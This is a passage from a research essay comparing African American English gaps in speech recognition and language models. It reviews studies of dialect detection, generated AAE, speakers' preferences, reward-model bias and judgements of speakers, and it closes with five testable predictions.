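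Results from speech recognition lean towards the second outcome. Larger versions of Whisper had a smaller absolute gap but a higher ratio, and in the test of 16 recognisers, only two of the eight sets of recordings showed a clear narrowing over time. Whether this record applies to language models depends on how similar the two technologies are.

### Tasks with and without a right answer

The comparison works best where a task has one right answer. Researchers can check a transcript against what the speaker said, and a maths answer against the correct solution, so in both cases they can hold the content fixed, change the dialect and count the extra errors. Open-ended replies have no single right answer, and there is no agreement even on which dialect they should be in.

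De Timmerman and colleagues tested separately whether models recognise AAE and whether they use it. For recognition, they had models look for five features of AAE grammar, such as habitual "be", in 100 five-turn conversation excerpts from CORAAL. They scored the models against a linguist's labels on a scale from 0 to 1, where both missed features and false alarms lower the score. For use, they had the models write the next turn of each conversation 50 times, without mentioning dialect in the prompt. A separate program counted the turns that contained at least one of the five features.

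| | Detection score | Next turns with an AAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.84 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 0.62 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | 7.5% |
| The real speakers | | 14% |

Reasoning made Gemini much better at identifying African American English, but Gemini also used the dialect slightly less. We can apparently infer little about how a model will write from how well it understands a dialect.

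The size of the shortfall is less certain. The 14% comes from only 100 real turns, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. The models were also given a one-line summary, in mainstream English, of what each turn should convey, which may have nudged them towards mainstream wording. Both models were the cheaper versions of their makers' products in 2025. The same linguist, who was not an AAE speaker, also judged which continuations sounded most natural and mostly preferred GPT-4.1 mini's, which were longer.

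Models behave differently when the prompt asks for AAE. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models write tweets and life-story interviews in AAE, and compared them with real tweets and with CORAAL. These are the counts per 10,000 sentences in the tweets:

| Feature | Real tweets | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o mini |
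|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| "Done", as in "I done lost my wallet" | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |
| Multiple negation | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| No form of "be", as in "your mama a weight-lifter" | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |

Llama used "ain't" nearly four times as often as it appeared in the real tweets, and habitual "be" a tenth as often. Underuse was more common than overuse across the whole study, but each model got the proportions wrong in its own way. GPT-4o mini almost never wrote "ain't" in the interviews, though it did so quite often in tweets.

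The last row deserves less trust than the others. Dunlap and McCoy's detector for missing forms of "be" was 96% accurate on hand-checked sentences from CORAAL. By their count, only about 3.5% of CORAAL sentences have this feature, so a program that never reported it would also be right about 96% of the time.

The generated interviews relied on stock themes such as absent fathers, gangs and basketball as an escape. They were also more cheerful than the real ones, especially GPT-4o mini's. Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews per model for themes but did not count how often the same themes appear in CORAAL, where people also talk about hard times. The prompt also told the model to be an African American from a particular city, so the stereotypes may come from the stated race rather than the dialect.

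### What AAE speakers want from replies

AAE speakers don't all want replies in AAE, so a model's failure to use it isn't always an error. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations, including customer service, email and text messages. Most preferred either mainstream English or a setting that let them choose. Mainstream English was the most popular choice for email, while more people were happy for a model to adapt automatically in text messages.

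Another group of Black Americans rated continuations of real AAE conversations without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On a scale from −2 to 2 for containing AAE features, they gave GPT-4o mini's continuations 1.18 and the real speakers' 0.18. They mostly didn't find the models' AAE mocking or offensive, though they rated Llama's tweets as slightly mocking. So a model with real examples to follow can produce AAE that many speakers accept, but it may use more AAE features than a person would.

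People were less keen on an assistant that used African American English (AAE) with them. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), 498 AAE speakers answered hard questions about short videos, with suggestions from an agent that used AAE and one that used mainstream English. Participants trusted the mainstream agent more and found it less frustrating. These differences were small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but the preference for mainstream English was clearer when participants had to choose an agent (0.44). One participant said of the AAE agent that "her answers felt more like me talking", while another said it "sounds like a joke and not natural".

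The agents were scripts, not live models, and their AAE consisted of ten stock phrases that GPT-4 had translated from lines like "I'd be happy to help". These phrases probably didn't sound natural. The result shows that people dislike this kind of AAE from a machine, but it is weaker evidence of how they would react to better AAE.

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of African American English (AAE) that chatbots used. Twelve students who regularly spoke AAE rated nine text chatbots that used it below one that used mainstream English on every quality, and heavier AAE generally got lower ratings. With spoken chatbots, eight raters preferred an African American voice, and liked it best with mainstream wording. Some of the text raters said that most of the AAE sounded like a young man's, although the intended persona was a middle-aged woman. The samples are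 very small, but the results suggest that people may welcome a familiar accent while finding a chatbot's imitation of their grammar false.

Ignoring AAE can also harm users. In *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), 13 Black Americans described writing tools that failed to recognise common names and expressions and "corrected" them, which they found hurtful. They were uneasy when the tools tried to imitate AAE, too. Many still valued the tools for making their writing look more professional.

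The speakers in these studies mainly share a wish to decide for themselves which dialect a model replies in. That choice is better left to the user, and no equivalent of word error rate can score it. A model should understand AAE no matter who writes it, and the lessons of speech recognition apply to that task.

### Recorded speech and existing text

Speech researchers who wanted natural AAE often had to record it. Howard University collected 600 hours by holding events in several cities and having each volunteer record for weeks. Text looks easier to obtain, because hundreds of thousands of AAE documents are already in public training collections, and a developer could keep more of them by changing a filter.

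The difference is smaller than it looks. Google also found AAE in voice searches it already had, but those searches contain little natural AAE because people adapt their speech to machines. Text has a similar problem, because many AAE speakers write in mainstream English, and much of what classifiers label as AAE is lyrics, marketing or imitation. Keeping more of that material in the training data might teach a model a caricature of the dialect. One would expect such training text to produce the uneven mixtures in Dunlap and McCoy's results, although the results can't show that it was the cause.

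Transcripts of ordinary conversation would be a better source, but if developers make them with speech recognition, its errors become training text. When Martin and Tang tested Google's service in 2020, it recognised only about a third of the instances of habitual "be" in single utterances, so training text made with it would have had the word replaced or missing most of the time. Current recognisers may do better, but developers should check before relying on them.

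Held and colleagues found some evidence that the amount of text affects progress. Models improved faster on the English of countries that had more English speakers online when researchers collected the test texts (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten countries). Population is only a stand-in for the amount of training text, and ten countries is a small sample, but the pattern held for all three training collections. If it also holds for AAE, adding AAE text should affect both where the gap starts and how fast it closes.

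Increasing a model's size doesn't always remove an existing bias. *DialectLLM* found that larger models were better at identifying and writing dialects, yet Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English only 33% of the time and labelled 31% of the Canadian conversations as American.

### Training on preferences

A conventional speech recogniser learns to reproduce transcripts of what people said. Its training has no equivalent of the stage in which reward models shape a language model's answers, so we can learn little from accent gaps in speech recognition about any dialect gaps introduced at that stage.

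This stage could undo earlier repairs, and its effects are hard to predict. Yang compared two reward models built on versions of the same Llama model. The one built on the version trained only to predict text scored problems in mainstream English 0.41 higher on average than those in AAE, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored AAE higher by 0.19. A developer who checked one for dialect bias would have learned little about the other.

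The studies of what speakers want also make it less clear that reward models are prejudiced when they prefer mainstream replies. A reward model trained only on ratings from AAE speakers like those in *Not Like Us, Hunty* would probably prefer mainstream replies too. Mire and colleagues also found that reward models were worse at picking the better answer when the text was in AAE, which is a more serious fault because no user benefits from it.

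More diverse raters would help with that fault, but they couldn't settle which dialect to reward, because that depends on the person and the occasion. An automatic dialect score is no substitute for raters, because in Painter and colleagues' experiments, the method that raised the score most produced the answers that a judge found least dialectal.

### Judgements of the speaker

Transcription alone can't rate a speaker lower. Its transcripts can be passed to another program that does, as with Whisper's transcripts of the maths tutors, but in that case most of the remedy was better recognition.

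A language model that screens job applicants both interprets their writing and judges them. It may interpret "he nice" correctly and still give the writer a lower score. General progress is least reassuring here, because a model that gets better at detecting AAE also gets better at identifying people it could treat differently. De Timmerman and colleagues found that reasoning can greatly improve detection, but they did not test whether unequal treatment increases as detection improves.

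Comparing results on the same content works for both technologies. Identical phrases spoken by different people were used to isolate recognition errors, and the matched guise isolates judgement gaps by giving a model the same content in different dialects. The right result is also clear for most decisions, since an applicant's score shouldn't change with dialect if the content is the same. Developers therefore have a target for these decisions, but not for the style of open-ended replies.

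### What developers measure

If gaps last until someone measures them, it matters whether anyone does. Metzger and colleagues could check this for speech recognisers by counting the accent tests in technical reports. The closest equivalent for language models is the system card, the document in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe a new model's test results and risks. Counting the tests of written dialects and spoken accents in system cards would show how well the comparison between the two technologies holds.

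A useful entry would give the error rate for each dialect on the same problems, alongside the previous model's rates. An average over many varieties would not be enough, as Meta's use of all of Common Voice showed. Measuring these rates should be cheaper than running an accent test, because a program can grade answers to ReDial's problems and nobody has to record speakers.

### Five predictions

These run roughly from the most to the least secure.

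1. **The gap on problems with known answers will shrink in points but not in proportion.** The speech precedent is Whisper, whose larger models had smaller absolute gaps and larger ratios on the Speech Accent Archive. It carries over if AAE remains a small part of the training text and developers don't work on it specifically. A new model with no such work and a ratio clearly moving towards 1.0 on the same version of ReDial would refute it, as would an absolute gap that grew. The test will soon need more problems, because a gap of 1.5 points is only 18 problems in 1,200.

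2. **Gains from a repair will shrink on AAE from a new source.** The speech precedent is the fine-tuned version of Whisper that improved on CORAAL and then failed on the Princeville film. The lesson applies to any repair that researchers tune and test on one collection, which includes activation steering on tweets. If steering kept most of its benefit on emails and essays by AAE speakers, the prediction would be wrong for that method.

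3. **Some new models will do worse on AAE than the models they replace, even as their average scores rise.** Microsoft's recogniser for Netherlands Dutch got worse in 19 of 20 comparisons within about a year, and several newer recognisers lost ground on particular accents. This carries over if companies choose what to release mainly by tests in mainstream English. To refute it, someone could run five successive releases from each of three companies on one fixed set of AAE problems and find no statistically clear decline.

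4. **Natural AAE in the training text will help more than the same amount of lyrics, tweets or rule-made AAE.** The support from speech is indirect. WavLM, which trained on more varied audio than its rivals, had the smallest absolute gap on AAE, while XLS-R gained little from having far more audio of other kinds. The condition is that later filtering and post-training leave the benefit intact. Training otherwise identical models on each kind of text would test this, and equal results on problems written by AAE speakers would refute it.

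5. **Closing the quality gap will not close the judgement gap.** When everyone read the same interview script, Google's and OpenAI's models still gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than Americans and Britons. This carries over if written dialect affects ratings in the way that accent does, which the matched-text studies suggest. It would fail if a model trained only to solve problems equally well in both dialects also began to rate matched messages equally. Few of the repair studies would need much extra work to check, since they already have the paired texts.
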